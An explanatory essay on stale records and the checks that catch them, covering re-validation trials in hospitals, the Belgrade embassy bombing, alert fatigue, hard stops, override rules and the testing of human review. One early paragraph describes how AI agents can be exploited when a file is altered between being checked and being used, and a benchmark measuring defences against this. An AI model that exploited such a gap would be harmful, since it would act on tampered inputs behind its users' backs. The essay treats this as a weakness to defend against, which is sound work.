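Checks go out of date too. Programmers refer to the gap between time of check and time of use, which is the period between a program confirming something and acting on it. If 30 percent of incomes change each year, a payment made a month after the check has a 2.5 percent chance of relying on an income that has since changed. For buildings that change at 2 percent a year, the chance after the same delay is less than 0.2 percent.

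The acceptable gap between checking an input and using it therefore depends on the fact being checked. In the Therac-25, a gap of eight seconds was too long. The school in Minab had been separate from the base for about nine years, so a proper check several weeks before the strike would have been recent enough.

AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, have the same weakness. An agent might read a file, decide it is safe, and then act on it after somebody has altered it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a test of 66 realistic tasks to measure this. They tried rewriting the user's request, monitoring for changes, and combining tools so that checking and acting became one step. All three together cut the share of vulnerable runs only from 12 to 8 percent.

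Checking immediately before acting is safest. When that isn't possible, software can store the version of the record that somebody checked and block the action if the version has changed. This takes little effort and is reliable, but it catches only changes that somebody has entered.

### Observation dates and expiry

Staff can do these sums only if they know when somebody last looked at the thing the record describes. Most databases store the date of the last edit, which can be much more recent. Ms Marsh's allergy appears in a note from last week, but nobody has observed it since 1994. If an analyst reviews a target in 2026 using a picture from 2019, the observation date should stay at 2019.

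A good record therefore has a separate field for the date of the last observation, which doesn't change when someone copies or rereads the record. It also shows who made the observation and how. This history, called provenance, also helps people judge whether two records are independent. If nobody knows the observation date, it is safest to treat the record as expired.

The next step is to set an expiry for each type of record. Rearranging the first formula gives the maximum age for an acceptable risk p:

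t = −ln(1 − p) / λ

For small risks this is close to p / λ. The rates in the table are assumptions to show how much the answer varies.

| Type of record | Assumed rate of change | Expiry for a 1% risk | Expiry for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a building | 2% a year | 6 months | 2.6 years |
| Home address | 10% a year | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| Income | 30% a year | 12 days | 2 months |

An office might accept a 5 percent risk for a newsletter's address list and much less than 1 percent for a list of targets. When a record expires, it should prompt a question rather than be deleted. Ms Marsh's entry may be out of date, but if she is still allergic to penicillin, a doctor who never saw the entry could give her the drug.

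Websites and other computer systems already use expiry times widely to keep stored copies of data reasonably fresh. Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*, call this the standard approach but find it impractical for applications that need very fresh data. A very short expiry makes the system fetch the same data repeatedly, usually when nothing has changed.

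People face the same problem at a slower pace. Reviewing all 100,000 sites every six months, at an hour each, would take about 118 full-time analysts. But if the military plans to strike 1,000 of them, checking just those takes 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people. Checking records again just before they are used takes far less work than keeping the whole database current, and it leaves less time for a record to go out of date between the check and its use.

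### A trial of re-validation

The best evidence that such a check works comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes order a drug or test with the wrong patient's chart open. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 4,028 ordering staff, including doctors, into three groups. One group worked as usual. The second saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click once to confirm them. The third had to type in the patient's initials, sex and age to reach the order screen, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

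The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions between December 2010 and June 2011. The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 percent, and typing the details reduced them by 40 percent. Allowing for chance, the real reduction from typing was probably between 29 and 50 percent. Typing added about 6.6 seconds to each session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016).

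There were too many orders for people to watch, so Adelman and colleagues used a computer to find cases where a doctor placed an order, cancelled it within ten minutes and then placed it for a different patient within the next ten. When they telephoned the doctors soon afterwards, 170 of 223 cases turned out to be orders placed for the wrong patient.

This method misses every wrong order that the doctor didn't notice. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, describe the errors it captures as near misses, caught and corrected before they reach the patient. So the trial shows that retyping prevents slips that doctors would soon have noticed. It probably also prevents some that they wouldn't have noticed, since both kinds can start with a click on the wrong name, but the 40 percent figure may not apply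 to those.

Later projects found similar effects. At a Bronx hospital, near misses in the emergency department fell from about six a week to four after staff had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that doctors often noticed they had the wrong chart before they had typed anything. The time added by the check fell from 6.2 seconds to 4.0 as they got used to it. The project lasted only eight weeks and had no control group, so it is much weaker evidence than the trial.

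In five New York emergency departments, a check with a compulsory 2.5-second pause cut wrong-patient orders from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the check takes 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each error avoided, or about two minutes a shift. By Deming's rule, the pause is worthwhile if the average wrong-patient order does more harm than the loss of 1.5 hours of a doctor's time. Many such orders do no harm because the doctor cancels them at once, but a few could be fatal.

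Some checks take no extra time, such as a photograph in the chart that reminds clinicians who the patient is. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* studied more than 2.5 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the chart displayed the patient's photograph. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40 percent lower odds of these events when patients had a photograph. Neither study assigned the photographs at random, so patients with a photograph may have differed in other ways.

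Checks that sound sensible can also fail. US safety guidance used to recommend that doctors have only one chart open at a time. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) dropped this advice in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, after a randomised trial and several other studies found no benefit. Some doctors had got round the limit by using a colleague's login. Staff can also get round a barcode check by scanning a copy of the patient's wristband away from the bedside. The software accepts the scan even though nobody has confirmed who is in the bed.

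All of these checks confirm whose record is open, but they don't confirm that the record is accurate. A doctor could type Ms Marsh's initials correctly and still rely on her old allergy entry, unless somebody asked her whether it was still right.

### The Belgrade bombing and independent sources

Ms Marsh can answer questions about herself, but a military planner usually has to rely on databases. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They meant to hit the headquarters of a military supply agency about 300 metres away. The CIA had proposed the target, and its director explained the mistake to Congress that July.

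According to *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), the CIA had the intended target's correct street address but needed its coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated them from maps, using a land-navigation method that gives only an approximate position, and picked the wrong building. This processing error gave everyone who later reviewed the target a wrong input.

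Planners checked whether any embassies, hospitals or schools were nearby. But the Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, and every database that listed it still placed it at its old site, about four miles away.

Suppose each of four databases has a 5 percent chance of being out of date about a particular building. If they are independent, the chance that all four are out of date is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. If they all depend on the same report of a move, they are all out of date whenever nobody enters that report, so the chance is still 1 in 20. This can happen even if the databases don't copy each other. Tenet said the people who maintained the databases concentrated on targets and paid little attention to foreign embassies, so all the databases were likely to miss the same move.

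The military's review of the coordinates was even less independent. Reviewers compared the numbers on the target sheet with those an analyst at the government mapping agency had entered in the database. This could catch a typing error but not the original mistake, which is why Tenet called the process "circular".

Better sources existed. American officials had visited the embassy at its new address, some CIA employees knew where it was, and some maps showed it correctly. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Satellite pictures were an independent source, but they showed no flags or seals on the building. A source has to be both independent and able to reveal the particular error. In Minab, pictures of a football pitch and playground markings could have revealed the error.

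One intelligence officer remembered that the supply agency was a block away from the proposed target. He called the task force in Naples three days before the strike. He then found more evidence but left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he called again on the night of the bombing, the aircraft was already on its way. The people in Naples thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target. The chairman of the House intelligence committee, whose staff interviewed both sides, attributed this to simple miscommunication.

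Nobody had removed a check because a machine made it look unnecessary. The CIA didn't normally prepare target proposals on its own and had no written procedure for doing so. Tenet also said that database upkeep was often the first thing cut when resources were tight. He had warned about the databases in a secret document two months before the bombing, according to *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000).

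Afterwards, the government set up faster procedures for urgent database updates and told its agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moved. It also planned that in future conflicts it would ask other governments where their buildings were. I think the last change is the most valuable, because China's account of its embassy's location doesn't depend on an American database.

### Corrections that reach every copy

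With both the 1997 report on the embassy and the 2019 analyst's note on Minab, somebody found out the truth, but the correction never reached the record that planners used.

The simplest solution is to keep one master record and have every other system read from it. If that isn't possible, the master system should keep a list of who holds copies, send them each correction and confirm that they have applied it. Otherwise the delays add up. If the master record is correct 95 percent of the time and a copy matches it 95 percent of the time, the copy can be relied on only about 90 percent of the time.

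Moving information between organisations is especially risky. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues, 2026) compares France's official records of rooftop solar panels with aerial photographs. Of the roughly 130 companies that run France's local electricity networks, one large company covers most of the country. In places served by one of the smaller companies, the grid operator's records covered 42 percent less of the detected solar capacity than in other places in the same department (a French administrative area).

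The smallest companies report only twice a year, while larger ones report monthly. But some companies that report monthly had records no more complete than the rest, so frequency doesn't explain the whole gap. Kasmi and colleagues suspect that the smaller companies' systems are poorly connected to the national one. If some updates are lost in transfer, sending them more often won't help much.

A correction should also reach decisions people have already made. If the council learns that an income record was false in March, it needs a list of the payments based on that record.

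### Data validation in machine-learning pipelines

Software can do some of this checking automatically. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google (2019) argued that engineers should treat data as seriously as the algorithm, because errors in a model's input can cancel out any gain in its speed or accuracy. Their system compared each new batch of data with a description of what it should contain, such as which fields must be present and which values are allowed.

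A test like this will find a missing income or an age of 212, but not an income that was right last year and is now out of date. Newer tools write tests to suit the task that will use the data, so that a fault in a column the task never reads doesn't set off an alarm. *PrismaDV* (2026) describes one such tool, which learns which of its tests are useful by checking whether the task still succeeds when a test fails. If it does, the tool counts a false alarm. If the task fails too, the test may have found a real problem.

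This is a clever way to get feedback without asking a person, but it could be dangerous when records are stale. If a test correctly flags an old income record and the benefit calculation still runs without errors, the tool could learn to ignore the warning. Success must be judged by whether the decision was right, which somebody can establish only with evidence from outside the file.

Many organisations also use drift detectors, which compare the overall pattern of incoming data with that of an earlier period. These can give many false alarms. If a detector tests 50 fields a day with a 5 percent false-alarm rate per test, staff get an average of 2.5 false alarms a day, or 75 in a 30-day month. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that one popular measure, the population stability index, gave frequent false alarms when batches had fewer than about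 200 records. A stricter threshold that accounted for the number of tests greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real changes.

Engineers haven't solved this trade-off. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry practice, lists alert fatigue, choosing thresholds and automatically repairing bad data among the open problems.

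Drift detectors are useful when a feed breaks or a large employer closes, because many records change at once. They don't catch a change to a single building. If one base out of 100,000 becomes a school, the overall pattern stays the same and the database entry doesn't change.

### Comparing records with new images

Finding a change like that takes new evidence about the individual place. AI can now analyse satellite pictures and street photographs quickly enough to check large databases, though it also makes mistakes.

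The French solar study is a good example of how to use an imperfect source. The detection software found 84 percent of solar installations in a benchmark test, but only 61 percent once the whole process was in use. Kasmi and colleagues checked samples by hand to measure the software's errors in each area, then corrected the totals. They also left out official records dated after each photograph, because panels installed later would have looked like errors.

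Nationally, the records and the corrected estimate agreed to within 3.3 percent. But in 25 of the 93 areas, the records fell below the range that the researchers considered plausible. In southern Corsica, they included only 39 percent of the estimated capacity. Testing the records for internal consistency could not have found this shortfall, because unregistered installations have no entries to test. The method checks totals for an area, so it can't show whether the entry for a particular roof is right.

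*MAPS* (Ruan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to check individual records. It reads shop signs in dashcam pictures for Kuaishou, a Chinese video company that also lists local businesses, and decides whether to match each business to an existing record, add a new one or ignore the sign. In a test on 197 images, it made the right choice 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 69.6 percent for the best alternative. It takes about 21 seconds per image, while a person takes 90. Kuaishou sends uncertain cases to human reviewers and runs automatic checks on high-confidence ones before they enter the database.

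Even so, the system never removes a business. Ruan and colleagues point out that a shop's absence from one picture isn't reliable evidence that it has closed, since a lorry might have been in the way. Confirming that a shop has gone takes several pictures from different dates. This seriously limits the system's ability to find stale records, which often describe things that no longer exist.

Software can also recognise schools from above. *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity* (Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu, 2024) describes models trained for UNICEF in ten African countries. The best scored above 0.96 on a scale where 1 means finding every school with no false alarms. That is impressive, but the researchers had first removed pictures in which the school was missing or looked just like the buildings around it. The models probably made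 more mistakes in cities because hospitals, mosques and government buildings can look like schools. When checking a target list, mistaking a hospital for a school would be fairly harmless, because either should make planners stop and look again.

The official list of schools may be wrong too. Elmimouni, Fourati and Alouini (2026), in *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning*, found that some recorded school locations in the United States were in forests, deserts or the sea. A map can also become out of date. *A Multi-tiered Human-in-the-loop Approach for Interactive School Mapping* (2025) notes that its map shows a single point in time, and that tracking openings and closures would take a series of images.

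Comparing an image directly with a database produces many differences that are not errors, because databases often simplify the shapes of buildings. *Operational Change Detection for Geographical Information* (2025) calls the approach very promising for keeping maps up to date but very difficult, with results that are often too uncertain to use without a lot of further processing.

Few of these studies give a simple false-alarm rate, but *GeoAI-based post-segmentation quality validation of building footprints via spatial feature engineering* (2026) does. It tested software for finding wrong outlines in a set of 4,162 building footprints. The software flagged 1,044 outlines, of which 993 were wrong and 51 were correct, and missed another 144 wrong ones. It therefore caught 87 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of the correct outlines. Removing everything it flagged would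 cut the share of wrong outlines from 27 to 5 percent.

Those results depend on how many errors there were to find. Suppose an office checked 1,000 records with software that assesses the use of buildings and, optimistically, is just as accurate. If 2 percent of the records were false, the software would correctly flag about 17 and wrongly flag another 17, so half of its warnings would be false alarms. If the records were all seven years old and 13 percent were false, it would correctly flag about 114 and wrongly flag only 15. Nobody has published figures like these for the function that Palantir added to Maven. An office with reliable observation dates could run such software on its oldest records first, so that most of the warnings its staff had to deal with would be right.

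## Warnings and hard stops for inconsistent records

Flagging a record helps only if someone then finds out what is true. Suppose the council's software finds that an applicant's income record names an employer that closed last month. The reviewer should see the flag before she approves the payment, and so should the team that keeps the income records. The reviewer then has to check the record, for example by asking for a recent payslip or calling the applicant.

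In the meantime, the software should block an action if wrongly taking it would be harder to undo than wrongly delaying it. The council can hold back a new payment for a day with little harm. It should probably keep paying a family that already depends on the money, since HMRC did much of its harm by suspending child benefit before asking questions. There is a strong case for blocking a strike on a fixed site, because the site will usually still be there the next day.

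*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes two main kinds of control, soft stops and hard stops. The user usually only has to acknowledge a soft stop. A hard stop blocks the action, although it may let the user continue after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. Someone must be able to override a hard stop because many flags are wrong.

### Why most flags are false

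Suppose the council compares 1,000 income records with payroll tax data, and 20 of the records are wrong. Flagging every mismatch catches 18 of the wrong records (90 percent) but also flags 98 of the 980 correct ones (10 percent). The reviewer therefore gets 116 flags, of which 15.5 percent mark records that are wrong.

She should still follow up every flag. At $15 each, the 116 checks cost $1,740. If she settles each case correctly, they prevent 18 wrong decisions that would have cost $27,000. But she sees more than five false alarms for every real error, and there is nearly a one in five chance that her next ten flags will all be false. People in this position start dismissing warnings, including correct ones, without reading them, which is known as alert fatigue.

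The council could also text applicants to ask whether their income has changed, and interrupt the reviewer only when both the payroll data and the reply suggest a problem. In the table, the replies are assumed to be as accurate as the payroll comparison. The table also includes a narrower rule that flags only large mismatches. This rule is assumed to catch 60 percent of wrong records and flag 2 percent of correct ones.

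| Rule | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Wrong records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any payroll mismatch | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 2 |
| Both signals, fully independent | 16 | 10 | 62% | 4 |
| Both signals, sharing half their false alarms | 16 | 49 | 25% | 4 |
| Large payroll mismatches only | 12 | 20 | 38% | 8 |

A second signal taken from a copy of the payroll data would leave the share at 15.5 percent.

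Both stricter rules also miss some errors. Payroll data doesn't cover self-employment, so a rule that requires both signals would never flag a self-employed applicant, even if she clearly said that her income had changed. The narrower rule misses small errors, which may still matter to someone just above an income limit.

The office can keep the weaker flags. About 90 records have a payroll mismatch and no supporting reply, and about two of them are wrong. Checking all 90 costs $1,350 and prevents about $2,700 of damage. These records could wait in a queue while the 26 stronger flags interrupt the reviewer immediately.

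### How often clinicians override alerts

Hospitals have used automatic medication alerts for years, and doctors dismiss most of them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of alerts about drug interactions.

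Override rates can be even higher for allergy alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts from one large Alabama hospital in 2023. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of them, including 98.5 percent of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

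Many of these overrides were probably right. Fewer than one alert in ten involved the exact drug in the allergy record, and the rest involved related drugs. In 52 percent of alerts, the patient had already received the drug since the allergy was recorded. A record of giving a drug doesn't show whether the patient tolerated it, but it is good evidence for reviewing an entry like Ms Marsh's. Patients with at least one alert had 11 on average, so correcting one stale entry could prevent a series of false alarms.

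A hospital in Leuven, Belgium, checked whether its doctors' overrides of drug interaction alerts were reasonable. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, counted 38,409 alerts for interactions that the hospital classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2 percent of them, even though they had to type a reason and confirm it with a password each time. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2 percent.

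Half of Leuven's alerts concerned two blood thinners. The software looked for interacting drugs within seven days before or after a new order, so it often raised an alert when a doctor was switching from one to the other. The patient was actually on both drugs in 1.1 percent of the overrides of this kind that pharmacists reviewed. A shorter window would remove many of these false alarms. Van De Sijpe and colleagues recommend setting the window separately for each pair of drugs.

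An override rate also counts some sensible responses as failures. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6 percent of the time. The reason they chose most often was that they would repeat the measurement, which would re-validate the input.

People ignore good advice as well as false alarms. A 2026 trial at a group of Kenyan clinics tested AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during the visit. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that experts assessed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in the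 rest. The experts considered 71.6 percent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

Patient outcomes did not clearly improve. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others, and even after adjustment the difference could have been due to chance. Failures were too rare for the trial to rule out a modest benefit.

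### The hard-stop trial

Blocking an action is an obvious alternative to a warning that people ignore. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this at two Philadelphia hospitals between August 2006 and February 2007, in a randomised trial published in 2010. They wanted to stop doctors prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely.

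In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how they randomly divided nearly 2,000 clinicians into two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already the hospital's practice. In the other group, the computer blocked the order. This was a nearly hard stop, because clinicians could get round it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

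The block substantially changed prescribing. After 57 percent of the 194 blocks, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The same was true of 13.5 percent of the 148 occasions when the control group would have been blocked. The effect weakened after the first three months, but the groups differed until the end of the study.

The block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early because of these cases. The board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without it. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reported that none of the four patients was harmed.

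The block delayed necessary treatment for four of the 52 patients in that group who were involved in an alert, or about one in 13. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have heeded about 26 of the 194 blocks. They heeded 111, or 85 more, which is about 21 extra orders stopped for each patient whose treatment was delayed. Whether the benefits outweighed the harms depends on how many of those orders would have caused serious bleeding, which the trial did not measure. Strom and Schinnar also thought the balance was unclear.

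The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It included an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but anyone ordering warfarin was instructed to stop the antibiotic first. The alert did not mention an urgent need for warfarin, and two of the four delays involved warfarin.

Hard stops are safer when the action can wait. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (2023) describes a hospital's block on unnecessary tests for a bowel infection, with no reported harm from delayed testing. The hospital also recorded fewer infections. The test can't distinguish an infection from harmless bacteria, so part of that fall may be because fewer tests led to fewer mistaken diagnoses.

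Soft warnings can also have side effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviews 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. But after one hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic courses around heart surgery, wound infections rose.

A simple comparison shows when a block is worth having. Let p be the share of flags that are right, H the harm from a wrong action and D the harm from delaying a right one. If people would otherwise ignore the flag, and the delay is long enough to find the truth, blocking does more good than harm when

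p × H > (1 − p) × D

If 15.5 percent of warnings are right, blocking an action is worthwhile only when a wrong action would do at least 5.4 times as much harm as a needless delay. With two independent signals, 62 percent are right, and the required ratio falls to 0.6. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike. Even if only 15.5 percent of such warnings were right, a block would have been worthwhile unless delaying a valid strike did nearly a fifth as much harm as bombing a school.

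### Ranking flags and showing the evidence

Because a wrong block does so much harm, organisations should save blocks for flags that are likely to be right and dangerous to ignore. An eye and ear hospital in Shanghai uses three levels of alert. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that reminders stopped 1 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings that required a revision or a written reason stopped 54 percent, and mandatory revisions stopped 97 percent. The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so some of the gap may come from differences in the kinds of error at each level.

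The evidence for showing fewer alerts is stronger. In a randomised trial across nine Dutch intensive care units, software that warned only about drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care cut the use of those combinations by 12 percent. Hard stops may also be easier to accept when they are rare. One study, in a review described by the technology news site TechTarget, attributed clinicians' acceptance of a hard stop to how seldom it appeared.

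Severity labels alone don't solve the problem, as Leuven's very severe alerts show. The Kenyan clinics had to adjust their alerts repeatedly. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of AI Consult that OpenAI funded and helped to write. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, a yellow one shows a bell that the clinician can ignore, and green means no concern. The clinics kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature, but relaxed the rule on incomplete medical histories because it interrupted clinicians too often.

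Independent doctors found errors in 46 percent of the diagnoses that ended on red, 35 percent of those on yellow and 21 percent of those on green. The colours were therefore informative, but green is not proof that a record is right.

The reviewer also needs to see why the software raised the flag. For Ms Marsh, a useful alert would show "penicillin allergy, 1994" beside "amoxicillin given, 2021, no reaction". Leuven put its detailed explanations behind a "more information" button, and only 16 percent of the doctors who answered a survey had used it in the previous three months. The first version of AI Consult also required a click, and clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits. Both results are reasons to show the evidence without requiring a click, but neither study tested whether seeing the conflicting records side by side improves decisions.

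The timing of the check also matters. The Kenyan clinics considered running it when a patient left for the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change. They moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the notes.

### Who may override a flag

Many systems ask for a reason before they let someone override a warning. The stated reason makes the decision easier to review later, but it may not be the real one. Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless option, such as the default. Incorrect allergy information was the stated reason for only 0.4 percent of the overrides, although half of the alerts involved a drug that the patient had received since the allergy was recorded. An office that relied on these reasons to find stale records would miss nearly all of them.

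In Shanghai, prescriptions went ahead far more often when doctors had written a reason. Doctors had to write one only if they had already decided to override, so this doesn't show that asking for a reason encourages overrides. A better question for the council would be "what newer evidence have you seen?", with a space for the date and source, though none of these studies tested that wording.

The person who reviews an override should have nothing to lose by rejecting it. In Leuven, doctors accepted 79 percent of the pharmacists' recommendations, including all 88 about patients who really were on two blood thinners. The pharmacist service, including its other checks, took half of one full-time post. The pharmacists reviewed overrides after the doctor had placed the order, so they did not delay treatment. Reviewing afterwards can work for a drug taken over a week, but it would be too late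 for a missile launch. Van De Sijpe and colleagues did not compare the pharmacists with reviewers under pressure to work faster, so it is unclear how much the pharmacists' separate role contributed.

Shanghai's second review is weaker. If a pharmacist is online, the system sends them the doctor's reason, but it releases the prescription if they don't answer within 30 seconds. Pharmacists missed that deadline in 21 percent of the 1,384 cases they received. When they objected, the doctor could still overrule them by writing another reason, and did so in 60 of 220 cases. A busy hospital can't leave patients waiting indefinitely, but releasing prescriptions without an answer protects patients least when pharmacists are busiest.

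For the council, the rules might look like this.

| Situation | What the software blocks | Who may override |
|---|---|---|
| One weak signal | Nothing, but the record joins a queue | The reviewer |
| Two independent signals, and the payment can wait | The payment, until somebody obtains newer evidence | A colleague whose targets don't include cases closed |
| Two independent signals, and delay could cause serious harm | Nothing beyond a short first payment | The reviewer, with a colleague checking the same day |

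Seniority alone is a poor qualification for overriding a flag. A manager who has seen no newer evidence knows no more about the applicant's income than the reviewer, and is probably more concerned about the backlog.

### Logs and bulk approval

A log should keep the flagged record, the evidence shown, the decision, who made it and what turned out to be true. In the Kenyan study, managers could see everything except what turned out to be true, for more than 8,000 checks a day. They tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. This share began at 35 to 40 percent, about the same as for clinicians whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. It fell to 20 percent after the clinics made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Among clinicians who were not shown the alerts, it stayed at 40 percent. The changes overlapped,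 so the study can't show how much the log itself helped.

Ranking people this way could encourage them to invent data, because the quickest way to clear an alert about a missing temperature is to type a plausible one. The false record then hides the gap. Managers should therefore check a sample of cleared alerts against outside evidence.

Logs can also reveal faulty rules. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that told doctors to verify a patient's home medicines when they opened the process before the pharmacists had finished their part. But a log contains only what the rules can detect. In Shanghai, the system flagged two to four wrong doses a month of one nasal spray until pharmacists corrected the rule for children. In May, the first full month afterwards, it flagged 3,022.

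Most of these safeguards fail when people clear many flags with one action. Citigroup's trader dismissed a long list of warnings with one click, and Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches. These cases show how little attention each item can get, but not how much limiting bulk approval would improve decisions.

A complete ban on clearing flags in groups would waste time. If a broken payroll feed flags 300 records at once, one person can confirm the fault, check a sample and clear the group. The council could allow this when all the flags have the same confirmed cause, and require separate decisions for the rest. If the reviewer cleared all 116 flags from the earlier example together, she would approve 18 wrong records, and the log would show that she had dealt with every flag.

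## How to test whether a human check can be removed

Before HMRC dropped its payroll check, it had a fair idea of how useful the check was, because the pilot had shown that the check cleared about one case in eight. Many offices know only how many cases their reviewers handle and how many they send back.

A useful log has one line for each correction, where the reviewer notes what was wrong, whether the error was already in the record, what evidence revealed it, and what would have happened if the decision had gone out uncorrected. In three months, the council's reviewer would log about 38 corrections from 2,080 cases. If 33 were input errors and five were processing errors, her manager could see that better software would replace only a small part of her work.

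The log omits errors that the reviewer missed. If she never looks outside the file, she will log almost no input errors, and the records will appear perfect. The log also omits errors that the check prevents, because an applicant who knows that somebody may phone her employer has more reason to report a new job.

### Running both processes side by side

In parallel running, an office puts live cases through both the old process and the new one, but acts only on the old one's decisions. Differences between the two sets of decisions show what would change if the office switched.

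*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of this kind on Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI found 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32 percent and found more cancers. The researchers then ran the AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The data had shifted enough that the AI's threshold for flagging a scan needed resetting. A hospital that had tested the AI only on past mammograms would have discovered this after the AI was already affecting patients' care.

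A hospital can also add the AI before removing a radiologist. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than two radiologists alone but saves no reading time.

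Parallel running can miss errors caused by wrong records, because both processes may start from the same record and agree on the wrong answer. About 23 in every 1,000 of the council's cases are faulty. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of them will disagree with the software about 18 times, and the comparison will miss the other five. If she only rereads the file, she will disagree about twice, and the comparison will miss 21. The office therefore has to take a random sample of the cases where both processes agree and check those cases against outside evidence.

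The sample has to be large. If a share p of cases is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so 300 cases without an error are still consistent with a true error rate of 1 percent. Showing that fewer than one case in 10,000 is wrong would take about 30,000 cases without an error. For military strikes, nobody could responsibly collect that evidence by carrying out the strikes and counting the errors.

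### Planting known errors

Real bombs are far too rare at airports to show how well security officers find them. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Covert Testing*, a web page archived in 2012, describes software that randomly adds images of bombs and bomb parts to X-rays of real carry-on bags. Supervisors can then measure how many an officer detects and adjust the training.

An image on the screen tests only the person looking at it. The agency also ran tests with inert bombs, which can test the X-ray machine and the bag search too. The council should likewise plant a false record in the data that its software reads. If it adds the error only to the reviewer's screen, it will not learn whether the software would have flagged it.

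A good planted record looks ordinary and has a correct answer that a reviewer could find. The council could take an applicant whose employer has confirmed a pay rise and put her old income into a copy of her file. A reviewer will catch the error by phoning the employer, but not by just rereading the file. Somebody outside the team should keep the list of planted cases and withdraw each one before any money goes out.

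Suppose the council plants 20 arithmetic errors and 20 stale incomes, and the reviewer catches 18 of the arithmetic errors (90 percent) but only three of the stale incomes (15 percent). Her overall catch rate of 53 percent is far from both. Twenty stale incomes are also too few to estimate her catch rate precisely, because three catches out of 20 are consistent with a true rate from 3 to 38 percent. With 15 catches out of 100, the range narrows to between 9 and 24 percent.

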